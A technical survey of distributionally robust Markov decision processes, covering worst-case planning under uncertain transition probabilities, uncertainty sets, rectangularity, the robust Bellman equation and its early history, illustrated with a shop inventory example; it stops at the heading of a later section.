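# Distributionally robust Markov decision processes: origins, offline learning and online learning

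## The decision problem and its worst-case version

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a system that changes partly at random. It is the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the model's earlier use in operations research to the late 1940s and 1950s, when it was typically used to manage inventories. Solving an MDP requires taking the probabilities of the random changes as given. A distributionally robust MDP instead allows any probabilities within a set around a best guess. Solving it means finding the way of acting whose expected reward is highest under the worst probabilities in that set.

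### Stock control as an MDP

A shop sells one product, which it buys at 4 a unit and sells at 10. The shelf has room for two units. In each period one or two customers come, with probability 1/2 each. Every customer wants one unit and leaves if the shelf is empty. At the start of a period the shopkeeper counts the units on the shelf and orders more, which arrive immediately.

The count is the *state* s, the order is the *action* a, and the period's revenue minus the cost of the order is the *reward* r. The *transition kernel* P gives the probability P(s' | s, a) of each next state s' for every state and action. In the shop, demand determines these probabilities. If the shelf is empty and the shopkeeper orders two units, the next period starts with one unit or none, each with probability 1/2. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy*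 π is a rule that picks an action (possibly at random) in each state, and its *value* is the total reward it earns on average from a given starting state.

If the shop runs for H periods and then closes, backward calculation finds the best policy. Let V_h(s) be the best expected reward from period h to the end, starting in state s, and set V_{H+1} = 0. The Bellman equation is then

V_h(s) = max_a [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}(s') ].

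Suppose H = 2 and unsold stock is worthless at the end. In the last period, starting from an empty shelf, an order of one earns 6 for certain, while an order of two earns 12 or 2, for an average of 7. So V_2(0) = 7, and a unit already on the shelf saves its purchase price, which gives V_2(1) = 11. In the first period, an order of two earns 12 and leaves nothing, or earns 2 and leaves one unit, for an average of (12 + 7)/2 + (2 + 11)/2 = 16. An order of one yields 6 + 7 = 13, so the best policy is to fill the shelf in both periods.

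Many problems have no natural end. The usual device there is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward of period t by γ^t. Period labels then disappear from the equation:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s' | s, a) V(s') ].

The unknown V now appears on both sides of the equation. Value iteration solves for it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. Each pass takes on the order of S²A arithmetic operations, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Grand-Clément shows that some optimal policy for a discounted MDP picks one fixed action in each state, so using randomness or memory of the past cannot improve on it. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops after each period. The process then lasts 1/(1 − γ) periods on average, and this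 *effective horizon* corresponds to H.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller version of stock control. Stock can fall below zero, which represents a backlog of unfilled orders, and the shop pays a fixed charge per order plus holding and backlog costs. The reward is 1 − (cost / largest possible cost), so every reward lies between 0 and 1, as most of the theory assumes, and no value exceeds H (or 1/(1 − γ)). This rescaling does not change which policy is best, because it only multiplies all rewards by a positive number and adds a constant.

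### When the kernel is wrong

All of this assumes that the shopkeeper knows the true kernel. Usually the shopkeeper has only an estimate, from past sales or a simulator. Grand-Clément explains that solving the Bellman equation for the estimate and acting on the result is risky, because the value depends on the kernel in a complicated way. The probabilities of successive transitions multiply, so a policy that does well under one kernel may not do well under a similar one.

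A long horizon amplifies the effect of small errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it breaks, and survives each period with probability p. With discount factor γ, its expected discounted value is 1/(1 − γp). At γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 100 if it never breaks and about 50 if it breaks with probability 0.01 per period.

In the shop, too, a small error in a probability can change the best decision. Suppose the shelf is empty at the start of the last period, and let p be the probability that two customers come. Ordering two units earns 2 + 10p on average, while ordering one earns a certain 6. The larger order is better only if p is above 0.4, and the shopkeeper believes that p is 0.5.

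That belief can be wrong because of estimation error or because the environment has changed. After 20 periods of sales, an estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is more than the distance to the break-even point. More data reduces the error, and after 10,000 periods the standard error is 0.005. But if a rival opens across the road and p falls to 0.3, old sales records don't help, however many there are. In reinforcement learning, the common example of such a change is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator in which a program trains and the world in which it has to work.

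The two causes require different uncertainty sets. A set that covers estimation error should shrink as data accumulate. Grand-Clément gives the example of an interval around each estimated transition probability, with a width that depends on how often the data contain that transition. For a set that covers a change of environment, somebody must choose the size by judging how far conditions may move, because data from the old environment cannot determine it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, and Lu and colleagues use this second kind of set in their learning theory, with a fixed radius around the true kernel of the training environment. Estimation error arises separately, because the learner does not know that kernel and must estimate it.

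### The max-min objective

Write P0 for the *nominal kernel*, the transition probabilities of the training environment. The *uncertainty set* U^σ(P0) contains every kernel P that satisfies

D( P(· | s, a), P0(· | s, a) ) ≤ σ for every state s and action a,

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions and σ is the *radius*. The constraint applies to each state-action pair on its own, a property called rectangularity, on which the tractability of the problem largely depends. With V^{π,P} for the ordinary value of policy π under kernel P, the *robust value* of π and the best robust value are

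V^{π,σ}(s) = min_{P ∈ U^σ(P0)} V^{π,P}(s),  V^{⋆,σ}(s) = max_π V^{π,σ}(s).

This max-min problem is often described as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, then picks the kernel in the set that hurts that policy most. The adversary represents the minimization and need not be an actual opponent. Grand-Clément points out that the two sides are asymmetric in the basic model, because the policy may react to events as they unfold while the adversary fixes one kernel before the start.

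Suppose the adversary in the shop example can shift the demand probabilities by up to 0.2. If the shop orders two, the adversary lowers p to 0.3, and the expected profit drops from 7 to 5. If the shop orders one, the profit stays at 6 because one customer is sure to come. The robust choice in the last period is therefore to order one. If demand is in fact nominal, the shop earns 1 less on average than it would by ordering two. The usual complaint about worst-case planning is that it gives up return in the likely environment to protect against an unlikely one. The size of this loss depends on σ. At σ = 0 the set contains only P0 and the problem is an ordinary MDP. Other ways to handle an uncertain kernel include optimising a percentile of the return instead of its minimum, and Grand-Clément works out how several of them relate to the robust problem.

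Under rectangularity the Bellman equation still holds, but the expected next value is replaced by its minimum over the uncertainty set. In an ordinary MDP, one can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average without changing anything. This substitution is not valid in general in a robust MDP, because the adversary's choice also changes the average. In the shop example, sales depend on the demand that the adversary controls, so Lu and colleagues keep the reward inside the minimum for their inventory model. Shi and colleagues, like many others, avoid the issue by taking the reward to be a fixed function of state and action.

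### Three measures of distance

Most of the learning theory uses one of three choices for D. Let q be the nominal distribution over next states and p another candidate.

- Total variation (TV): ½ Σ |p(s') − q(s')|
- Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL): Σ p(s') log( p(s') / q(s') )
- Chi-squared divergence (χ²): Σ ( p(s') − q(s') )² / q(s')

TV is the simplest to interpret. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event, so it never exceeds 1. KL and χ² have no upper limit. Both divide by q(s'), and *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) states the convention that each is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q.

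Under this convention, an adversary confined to a KL or χ² ball of any finite radius can make rare states more likely but cannot give any probability to a state that has none under the nominal kernel. Within a TV ball, it can move up to σ of probability from any states to any other, including one that the nominal kernel never reaches. For each measure, the table takes the smallest ball that includes the shift from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7) in the shop example, and gives the highest probability that the adversary can then assign to a state that is rare or absent under the nominal kernel.

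| Measure | Radius that just allows the shift | Highest probability for a state with nominal probability 0.001 | Highest probability for a state with nominal probability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.20 |
| KL | 0.082 | about 0.03 | 0 |
| χ² | 0.16 | about 0.014 | 0 |

The same σ thus means different things under different measures. TV is at most √(KL/2) and at most √(χ²)/2, so a small KL or χ² ball always fits inside a small TV ball. The reverse is not true, because two distributions can be very close in TV and infinitely far apart in KL and χ².

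Suppose the shop has never had a period without customers, and P0 gives such a period probability zero. An adversary with a TV radius of 0.2 on demand can now move 0.2 of probability from "two customers" to "none". An order of two then earns 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 3 instead of 5, and an order of one earns 4 instead of 6. The order of one is still better, but both figures now depend on an event that never appears in the sales records. This is called *support shift*, where the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. The term also covers states so rare under the nominal kernel that a learner would hardly ever see them.

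Many papers exclude this possibility by defining TV as Σ q(s') · ½ |p(s')/q(s') − 1|, one of a family of divergences built from the ratio p/q, which admits only distributions p that are zero wherever q is zero. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* calls the result the restricted TV set and reports that most of the literature uses it. Lu and colleagues found the same restriction, often only implicit, in earlier sample-efficiency results for TV sets, which needed it for the formula that computes the worst case. They proved the formula without the restriction and conclude that the earlier results extend to the unrestricted set. Two theorems about "TV uncertainty" may still concern different adversaries, and the difference is large for a learner who can only gather data by acting.

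### One object, two names

The literature calls this model a "robust MDP" or a "distributionally robust MDP", and the two names now mostly mean the same thing. Shi and colleagues use "distributionally robust Markov decision processes" and abbreviate it to RMDPs, as does *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025). *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes "(Distributionally) Robust Markov Decision Process". The longer name fits well enough because each row of a kernel is a probability distribution, and distributionally robust optimization typically works with balls around a distribution. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) traces the link between that field and robust MDPs to a shared concern with shifts in the data.

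The name "distributionally robust MDP" originally meant a model in which the kernel is random and the adversary picks its distribution. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) still defines this model separately from the robust MDP, though it notes that their formulations are similar within its scope. Grand-Clément proves that the older model reduces to a robust MDP under standard conditions, so using the name for robust MDPs does little harm.

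### Where the data come from, and how to count them

If P0 is known, the problem is only computational. Otherwise, the learner needs data, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of getting it.

With a *generative model*, the learner can choose any state and action and sample the next state from a simulator any number of times. For example, it can repeatedly sample what follows an order of one unit when one unit is on the shelf. Shi and colleagues draw N samples for each of the SA state-action pairs, or NSA in total.

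In the *offline* setting, the learner has a *fixed dataset* and cannot add to it. For example, a new shopkeeper might have only the previous shopkeeper's ledger. If the predecessor never ordered two units, the ledger doesn't show what happens after such an order. *Coverage* describes how well the data include the states and actions that matter.

Under *interaction* (the "online" setting), the learner runs the shop itself for K episodes of H periods each and may change its policy after every episode. It has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and it sees only the states its own actions lead to.

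In all three settings, every sample comes from the nominal kernel, so the learner must estimate from nominal data how a policy would perform under the worst kernel in the set. With a TV set, this can require knowledge of states that are unreachable under the nominal kernel. A learner with a simulator can query those states directly, but one that learns by interaction cannot visit them.

The *sample complexity* of an algorithm is the number of samples it needs to return, with high probability, a policy π̂ that is ε-optimal:

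V^{⋆,σ}(s) − V^{π̂,σ}(s) ≤ ε.

Shi and colleagues require this for every starting state s, while Lu and colleagues require it for one fixed starting state. Researchers who use a generative model count samples in single transitions, whereas Lu and colleagues count them in episodes of H transitions each. Researchers state bounds on the number of samples in terms of S, A, σ, ε and either H or 1/(1 − γ). The symbol Õ means that a bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

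For interaction there is a second yardstick. If the learner plays policy π_k in episode k and every episode starts in state s_1, its *robust regret* after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V^{⋆,σ}(s_1) − V^{π_k,σ}(s_1) ].

Ordinary regret has the same form but uses ordinary values, so the rewards that the learner collects give direct evidence about it. They don't give direct evidence about robust regret, because the learner collects them under P0, while robust regret depends on each policy's value under its own worst kernel. A policy that earns high rewards in training may therefore still add a lot to robust regret.

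A bound on regret yields a bound on sample complexity. Suppose Regret(K) is at most C√K for some C that does not depend on K. Then a policy drawn at random from the K that the learner played falls short of the best robust value by at most C/√K on average. This shortfall is below ε once K exceeds C²/ε². If regret instead grows in proportion to K, the average shortfall does not shrink, however many episodes the learner plays.

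## 1973 to 2005: from robust control to robust dynamic programming

Planning for the least favourable probabilities is older than the robust MDP. In the statistical decision theory of the 1940s and 1950s, the statistician plays a game against nature, which chooses the unknown distribution of the data. Herbert Scarf's "A min-max solution of an inventory problem" (1958) applied this idea to a shop that orders once and knows only the mean and variance of demand, and found the order that maximizes expected profit under the worst distribution consistent with them. Lloyd Shapley's "Stochastic games" (1953) had already extended games to many periods, with two players whose actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, which studies the older model of that name, cites both works. In the 1980s, control engineers developed H-infinity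 control, which solves a similar max-min problem by designing a controller for the disturbance that does the most damage relative to its energy.

### From Satia and Lave to Bagnell, Ng and Schneider

Research on MDPs with uncertain kernels began in the 1960s. Silver (1963) treated the subject in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Later authors usually cite Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, as the start of the max-min approach. Satia and Lave assumed finitely many states, a fixed but unknown kernel and discounted rewards, and treated the uncertainty both as a game and in a Bayesian way. For the game, they adapted policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to better actions, to both the worst kernel (max-min)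 and the most favourable one (max-max). They used the two results as lower and upper bounds in the Bayesian problem.

In the max-min version, computing a policy's value requires minimizing over transition kernels. Satia and Lave fixed a kernel, solved for the policy's value, found the worst kernel for that value, and repeated this until nothing changed. Iyengar (2002) objects in *Robust dynamic programming* that they did not show that this procedure converges. However, the procedure is ordinary policy iteration for the adversary, who chooses the kernel, so it converges if the adversary always picks from finitely many corner points.

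White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the set of possible transition probabilities at each state-action pair by finitely many linear inequalities. These can express confidence limits and verbal statements such as "two customers are at least as likely as one". They gave max-min algorithms based on successive approximation and on modified policy iteration. A set described this way is a polytope, a region with flat faces. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, later argued against polytopes because general ones add a lot of computation, and because polytopes, especially separate intervals for each probability, can describe statistical error poorly and so produce very cautious policies.

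Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001), in *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, made the link to control theory explicit. They described the problem as a stochastic game whose equilibrium gives the value under the worst model, and showed that this framework generalizes minimax and H-infinity control. They also proved that finding the best policy for the worst model is NP-hard in general but tractable for convex uncertainty sets. The Bellman equation depends on how the adversary's choices at different times and states are related, which, according to Iyengar, neither they nor their predecessors discussed.

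### The two papers of 2005

Garud Iyengar at Columbia University and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui at Berkeley worked out the theory. They circulated reports from 2002 onwards and published their journal articles in 2005.

Iyengar allowed countably many states and actions, rewards that depend on the next state, and policies that may randomize and use the whole history. The sets of next-state distributions did not have to be convex. Under rectangularity, Iyengar proved that the Bellman equation holds with a minimum over these distributions, that deterministic policies without memory suffice, and that value iteration and policy iteration still work. The published version, Iyengar (2005), also proves that robust dynamic programming is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, which connects it to Shapley's model.

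Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, assumed finitely many states and actions and allowed nonconvex uncertainty sets. Their main theorem is that the problem's max-min and min-max values are equal, and the recursion follows from it. They also showed how to build the sets from data while keeping the amount of computation small.

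The two sides disagreed about who had proved what. Iyengar credits the sets and their fast solution to Nilim and El Ghaoui, but objects that their 2002 report stated the robust recursion without proving that it gives the robust value, and that the report's version was valid only for convex sets. These objections concern an early draft; the short 2003 version refers to a full proof in a January 2004 report and assumes only that the sets contain probability distributions.

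### Rectangularity

The term "rectangular" comes from economics. In the multiple-priors model of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), a person who cannot settle on one probability distribution holds a set of them and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. Over several periods, a plan that looks best today may no longer look best after new information arrives. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved when this cannot happen: the set of priors must be rectangular, and the person must update every prior in it by Bayes' rule. They took the term from Chen and Epstein's *Ambiguity, Risk, and Asset Returns in Continuous Time* (2002). Iyengar took it from a 2001 working-paper version of Epstein and Schneider's article and applied it to MDPs. Shapiro (2014) redefined it as a condition under which a multistage robust problem splits into one-stage problems, and related it to the theory of risk measures.

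For an MDP, let U(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the adversary may use after action a in state s. A set U of kernels is *(s,a)-rectangular* if

U = { P : P(· | s, a) ∈ U(s, a) for every s and a }.

U contains every combination of permitted rows. Iyengar's condition also applies over time, so the adversary may choose a new row from U(s, a) each time the process returns to (s, a). The balls U^σ(P0) used in the learning theory have this structure.

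Two numbers illustrate the name "rectangular". Suppose that in the shop the probability p of two customers lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The value of p when the shelf was empty and its value when the shelf held one unit are the coordinates of a point in a square. Customers don't know what was on the shelf, so the two values are equal and the point lies on the diagonal. A rectangular set contains the whole square, including points where the two values differ.

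Iyengar uses an urn example from Epstein and Schneider to show that rectangularity can make robust planning too pessimistic. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green, with between 15 and 45 blue. Someone draws a ball, announces at time 1 whether it is green, and reveals its colour at time 2. A bet pays 1 if the ball is red, so the probability of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix. But a rectangular adversary can use a different mix at each step. With 15 blue balls, the ball is not green with probability 45/90 = 0.5. With 45 blue balls, a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/75 = 0.4. The robust value of the bet is the product, 0.2, although no single mix gives that probability.

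Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how fast the environment changes. Iyengar considers it often appropriate over a finite horizon, where the sources of error in different periods tend to be independent. Over an infinite horizon the process returns to the same states, and Iyengar contrasts a road network with a data network. A driver returns to a junction after traffic has had time to change. In a data network, traffic returns to a node so quickly that the delays may still be the same, so an adversary that picks new delays on every visit is too strong. Much of the later work on weaker forms of rectangularity tries to reduce this excess caution.

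### The robust Bellman equation

Fix a policy that takes action a in state s in period h. Its robust value V_h^π(s) is the lowest expected reward from period h onwards, over all the adversary's choices P_h, ..., P_H. Let W(s') be the expected reward from period h + 1 onwards, starting in state s'. W depends on the later kernels P_{h+1}, ..., P_H but not on P_h. Then

V_h^π(s) = min over P_h, ..., P_H of Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) [ r_h(s, a, s') + W(s') ]

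≥ min over P_h of Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) [ r_h(s, a, s') + min over P_{h+1}, ..., P_H of W(s') ].

The inequality holds for any uncertainty set because the adversary in the second line may use different later kernels for each next state s', which can only lower the sum. The two lines are equal if a single choice of later kernels is worst for every next state and is still available after every choice of P_h. This step needs rectangularity, which lets the adversary take the worst row at each state, action and period without restricting its other choices. In the urn example, the first line gives 1/3 and the second gives 0.2.

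With equality, the last minimum in the second line is the robust value of the policy from period h + 1 onwards. The best robust value therefore satisfies

V_h(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s'} p(s') [ r_h(s, a, s') + V_{h+1}(s') ].

No policy's value can exceed the right-hand side, since its value from step h+1 onward is at most V_{h+1}. A policy that takes the maximizing action and then continues optimally attains this bound. Randomizing between actions doesn't help, because the adversary responds to each action separately and the value is an average of the actions' separate worst cases. If the adversary's choices for different actions in a state depend on each other, a randomized policy can be strictly better than any deterministic one.

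The shop with two periods and p between 0.3 and 0.7 illustrates the recursion. In the last period, the robust values are 6 for an empty shelf (order one unit) and 10 for a shelf with one unit (order nothing and sell it). In the first period, starting from an empty shelf, ordering two units either earns 12 and leaves the shelf empty or earns 2 and leaves one unit. Adding the last-period values gives totals of 18 and 12, which average 13.8 at p = 0.3. Ordering one unit yields 6 + 6 = 12. The robust shopkeeper therefore orders two units in the first period, because an unsold unit can still be sold in the last, but orders only one in the last period if the shelf is empty again.

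Low demand is the worst case after an order of two in both periods, and demand makes no difference after the other orders. An adversary that had to use the same p in both periods would also choose 0.3, so the square gives the same values as its diagonal. Iyengar writes that the robust Bellman equation gives the robust value "if and only if" rectangularity holds, but the shop example shows that the "only if" can fail for a particular reward function.

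### The contraction, and what it does not prove

For discounted problems, the *robust Bellman operator* T turns a function V of the state into a new function:

(TV)(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s'} p(s') [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ].

T is a γ-contraction: if V and W are two functions whose largest difference over all states is d, then TV and TW differ by at most γd. For the proof, fix s and a and let p be the distribution that attains the minimum for W. The minimum for V is at most what this same p gives, so

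(minimum for V) − (minimum for W) ≤ γ Σ_{s'} p(s') [ V(s') − W(s') ] ≤ γd.

The rewards cancel because both sums use the same p. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, because the maximum of several numbers changes by no more than the largest change among them.

It follows that T has exactly one fixed point, and that applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. This argument doesn't depend on how the sets U(s, a) combine, so it holds with or without rectangularity. Rectangularity is needed to show that the fixed point is the best robust value. Iyengar proves this by substituting the equation into itself n times, which gives n nested minima. Under rectangularity, these merge into one minimum over kernels, and the remainder, of order γ^n, vanishes as n grows. For a set that is not rectangular,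 the fixed point is the robust value for the smallest rectangular set containing it. This is a lower bound on the original set's robust value, but it can be loose, for example 0.2 when the robust value is 1/3.

### Robust value iteration

The contraction gives an algorithm directly.

1. Choose an accuracy ε and set V(s) = 0 for every state.
2. For every state and action, compute the worst mean m(s, a) = min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ_{s'} p(s') [ r(s, a, s') + γ V(s') ].
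3. Set V_new(s) to the largest m(s, a) over the actions.
4. If V_new differs from V by less than (1 − γ)ε/(2γ) in every state, go to step 5. Otherwise replace V with V_new and return to step 2.
5. Compute m(s, a) once more, using V_new, and in each state choose the action with the largest m(s, a).

Nilim and El Ghaoui use this stopping rule. Once it is met, the contraction property implies that V_new is within ε/2 of the best robust value and that the robust value of the chosen policy is within ε/2 of V_new, so the policy is ε-optimal. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error after k passes is at most 10 × 0.9^k, which is below 0.01 after 66 passes.

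Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) still use the same iteration in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, replacing the nominal kernel with an estimated one.

Iyengar also gives a robust policy iteration, in which the value of a policy is the solution of a convex optimization problem. The third classical method for MDPs, linear programming, does not extend to the robust problem. Its constraints would take the form V(s) ≥ min_p (...), and the minimum on the right makes the feasible region nonconvex.

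### Max-min equals min-max

If the adversary had to pick its kernel first, the decision maker could respond to it, which can only help. So the max-min is never larger than the min-max. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the two are equal:

max_π min_P V^{π,P}(s) = min_P max_π V^{π,P}(s).

They call this perfect duality, and it follows quickly from the Bellman equation. Let V* be the fixed point of T. For every pair (s, a), including actions that the robust policy never takes, let P*(· | s, a) be the distribution that attains the minimum for V*. By rectangularity, these rows form a kernel in the set. Under P*, the robust Bellman equation for V* is an ordinary Bellman equation, so no policy has a value above V*. The min-max is therefore at most V*, which is the max-min.

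The result also holds if the two sides move in turn, one period at a time. Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that it doesn't matter who plays first.

Duality also resolves part of the concern about an adversary that can change the kernel over time. The true kernel may be unknown but fixed. For a policy that always acts the same way in the same state, Iyengar proves that a fixed kernel can do as much harm as a changing one, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP and needs no memory to solve it. Iyengar adds that the decision maker should not use such a policy against a fixed kernel, and should instead learn from experience. Learning does not improve the worst-case value, because P* is itself fixed and no policy, with or without memory, earns more than V* under it. A learning policy can still earn more than the robust one if the true kernel is less harmful than P*.

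These results apply to infinite-horizon discounted problems. Over a finite horizon, the worst row may differ from period to period, so the worst fixed kernel can be strictly less harmful than one that changes over time. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the fixed-kernel problem hard to solve and used the changing-kernel problem as a conservative bound. With discounting, the gap between the two problems' optimal values shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

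### One unknown instead of S

Step 2 of the algorithm computes the worst mean over U(s, a), which is an optimization over S probabilities. Each pass must solve this problem for all SA state-action pairs. Convex duality reduces each problem to a search over one number.

Take a KL ball of radius σ around the nominal distribution q, and let v(s') be the value of next state s' (including the reward, if it depends on s'). The task is to minimize Σ p(s') v(s') subject to KL(p‖q) ≤ σ. Attach a price λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and minimize

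Σ p(s') v(s') + λ [ Σ p(s') log( p(s') / q(s') ) − σ ]

over all distributions p. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(s') proportional to q(s') exp(−v(s')/λ). The adversary multiplies the probability of each state by a factor that falls exponentially with its value, and a lower price allows a stronger shift. Substituting this p back leaves

−λ log Σ q(s') exp(−v(s')/λ) − λσ.

For any p inside the ball, the added term is zero or negative, so this expression never exceeds the true minimum. Because the ball is convex and has an interior, the expression's maximum over λ equals that minimum. The expression is concave in λ, so bisection finds the best λ quickly. The optimum is λ = 0 when σ is at least −log of the nominal probability of the worst value, because the ball is then large enough for the adversary to put all probability on that value.

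The corresponding formulas for the three measures are as follows, with E and Var for the mean and variance under q.

- KL: max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[exp(−v/λ)] − λσ }
- TV: max over η of { E[min(v, η)] − σ(η − min v) }
- χ²: max over η of { E[min(v, η)] − √( σ Var[min(v, η)] ) }

In the TV and χ² formulas, η acts as a cap on v and ranges from its lowest to its highest value. The adversary removes all probability from the states with values above the optimal cap. If this cap equals the highest value of v, the χ² formula gives the mean minus √σ standard deviations.

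All three results date from before 2005. Iyengar credits the KL sets to Nilim and El Ghaoui, but reports that for χ² they could solve only a simplified problem that allowed negative probabilities. Iyengar solved the full χ² problem and presents the analysis of the TV set, stated equivalently as a bound on Σ |p(s') − q(s')|, as new. That derivation never divides by a nominal probability, so it also covers the unrestricted TV ball, for which Lu and colleagues gave a proof in 2024. The TV and χ² problems take on the order of S log S operations, nearly all to sort the states by value.

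### One backup by hand

Suppose an action can lead to three states with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal mean value is 8.2.

With a TV radius of 0.2, the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the mean drops to 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. Raising η from 6 to 10 in the dual formula increases the first term by 0.7 per unit and the subtracted second term by 0.2 per unit, so the optimum is η = 10. The formula then also gives 8.2 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.2.

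With a KL radius of 0.1, bisection gives λ ≈ 8.5 and a worst-case mean of about 6.63. With a χ² radius of 0.1, the variance is 9.96, the cap stays at the largest value, and the worst-case mean is 8.2 − √0.996 ≈ 7.20. The last column of the table gives the full backup with a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Set | Worst probabilities | Worst mean | 0.5 + 0.9 × mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 8.20 | 7.88 |
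| TV, σ = 0.2 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | 6.20 | 6.08 |
| KL, σ = 0.1 | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 6.63 | 6.47 |
| χ², σ = 0.1 | 0.57, 0.24, 0.18 | 7.20 | 6.98 |

In this example, the KL adversary takes probability only from the best state, but it gives some of it to the middle state, whose probability the TV adversary does not change. Iyengar proposed the other two sets as approximations of the KL ball. The χ² ball with the same radius lies inside it, and the TV ball with radius √(σ/2) contains it. Accordingly, the KL result of 6.63 lies between the χ² result of 7.20 and the TV result of 5.96 at radius 0.224.

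### Sets built from data

Nilim and El Ghaoui wanted sets that describe estimation error well and are also easy to optimize over. Let f be the observed frequencies of the next states after some state and action. Their likelihood set contains every distribution p under which the data are not too improbable:

Σ_{s'} f(s') log p(s') ≥ β.

This is the same as KL(f‖p) ≤ σ for a suitable σ, with the unknown distribution p second. They also consider the entropy set KL(p‖q) ≤ σ, with p first and a reference distribution q, such as the estimate f, second. The order matters for states that never occur in the data. An entropy set around f excludes these states, but a likelihood set lets the adversary move up to 1 − e^(−σ) of the probability to them, which is 9.5% for σ = 0.1. A Bayesian variant adds prior counts to f. A set can also consist of K scenarios, which takes K times as much computation as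 ordinary dynamic programming.

Iyengar sets the radius σ from the number of observations. For n observations of a state-action pair, 2n times the KL divergence between the true and the estimated distribution approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. For 95% confidence, σ is therefore the 95% point of that chi-squared distribution divided by 2n. In the shop, demand has two outcomes and the 95% point is 3.84. After 20 periods with an estimate of 0.5, σ is 0.096 and p may lie anywhere between about 0.285 and 0.715. That range includes values below the break-even point of 0.4, so in the last period the robust shopkeeper orders one unit. After 200 periods with the same estimate, the lower end is about 0.43 and the order rises to two.

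### What robustness costs

An ordinary backup computes a mean, which takes on the order of S operations. Nilim and El Ghaoui solve the worst-case problem by bisection in S log(v_max/δ) operations, where v_max is an upper bound on the values and δ is the accuracy of the inner minimum. The total number of operations is larger than in ordinary dynamic programming by a factor of log(N/ε) over N periods, and by log(1/ε) in the discounted case. They describe this as "practically no extra computing cost".

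Measured times are less favorable, though still moderate. Iyengar solved random problems with 500 states, 10 actions and χ² sets. Robust and ordinary value iteration both needed a little over 150 passes, but the robust version took 8 to 9 seconds and the ordinary version 4.7. With 2,000 states, the robust version took 650 seconds, nearly five times the ordinary version's 136. Iyengar calls these results preliminary and notes that neither program was optimized.

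Nilim and El Ghaoui's numerical example is a path-planning problem in which the robust strategy gives a much shorter worst-case expected travel time, even if the uncertainty level is only a crude guess. In an earlier paper, *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong (2002) simulated a flight of 360 nautical miles with one possible storm across the direct route. The pilot receives a weather update every 15 minutes and may change course. In the data, a storm persisted until the next update in 80 of 100 cases, and a new storm appeared in 25 of 100.

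The usual practice of avoiding the whole zone made the flight 51.5% longer. An ordinary MDP policy reduced the delay to 8.02% if the storm probabilities were exactly right, but the delay was at least 25.1% if they were not. When the probabilities were uncertain, the robust policy, which used a likelihood set around the estimates, had almost 10% less delay than the ordinary one. The robust policy took 8.32 seconds to compute, compared with 3.83 seconds for the ordinary policy. The number of weather states doubles with each additional storm, which limits the method to about ten storms.

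Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on random problems in which the decision maker must choose when to stop a process. The uncertainty sets were entropy balls around an estimated kernel. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated kernel, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar attributed this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

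## 2006 to 2026: which uncertainty sets can be solved

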